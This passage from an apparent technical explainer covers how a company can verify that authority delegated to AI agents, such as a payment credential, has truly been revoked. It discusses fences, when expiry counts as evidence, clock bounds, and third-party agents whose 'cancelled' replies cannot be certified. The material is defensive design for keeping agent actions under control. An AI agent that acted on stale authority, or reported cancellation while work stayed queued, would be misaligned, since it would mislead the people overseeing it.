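These tests are far from a working deployment. They used no remote service, and each "effect" was an entry in a file. Some cases had the names of MCP or A2A endpoints, but only as labels. The broader claim, that the protocol never certifies a grant that is still active, rests on proofs with nine assumptions. These include that the list of systems is complete, every effect passes through a fenced system, nobody can forge a signature, and fences survive a crash. A company would have to show that each assumption holds for its own systems. Completing the list may be the hardest part, because it means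 finding every queue, timer and old API key that could still move money.

### When expiry counts as evidence

Mara's grant also ends without any revocation, at 10:00. It would be convenient to treat that time as proof that the work has ended, but the protocol accepts expiry as evidence only under three conditions:

- The system enforcing the limit gets the time from a trusted source.
- There is a known bound on how wrong its clock can be and how long an update takes to reach it.
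- The limit covers everything derived from the expired authority, including child credentials and queued jobs.

Under the tight settings in the earlier calculation, the payment system could accept a request until just before 10:00:41. Expiry therefore doesn't guarantee that a new request with the payment agent's credential will fail at 10:00:05, but it does from 10:00:41. Without a known limit on how slow the clock might be, expiry would never guarantee this.

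Mara's queued job fails the third condition if the worker pays from its own permanent account. The 10:00 expiry would stop a late payment only if the job carried that limit and the payment system enforced it at the commit point. A timeout would not do this, because it records only that the controller has stopped waiting.

### Providers that cannot be certified

Some providers can't supply the evidence. Suppose the currency agent's company replies "cancelled" but offers no way to ask which jobs remain, no fence, no enforced expiry and no final receipt. It could send the same reply whether it had deleted Mara's payment or left it in a forgotten retry queue, to go out at noon. Any rule that certified the first case would wrongly certify the second, so the verifier must return "indeterminate" in both. More computing power or a cleverer model wouldn't help, because the information that distinguishes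 the two cases never leaves the provider.

A signed "cancelled" reply proves who sent it, but not that the provider searched all its queues or can refuse a late job.

The company can avoid the problem by keeping the commit point on a system it controls. It could let the currency agent work out the exchange rate and prepare the transfer, but require the final payment to pass through the company's gateway, which holds the only credential the bank accepts. The gateway can then install a fence that stops anything left in the provider's queue from moving the company's money. This doesn't work if the currency agent pays suppliers from its own account and bills the company later. In that case, Mara's company should get a usable fence or a final receipt written into the contract before it delegates any payments, since it can't create that evidence afterwards.
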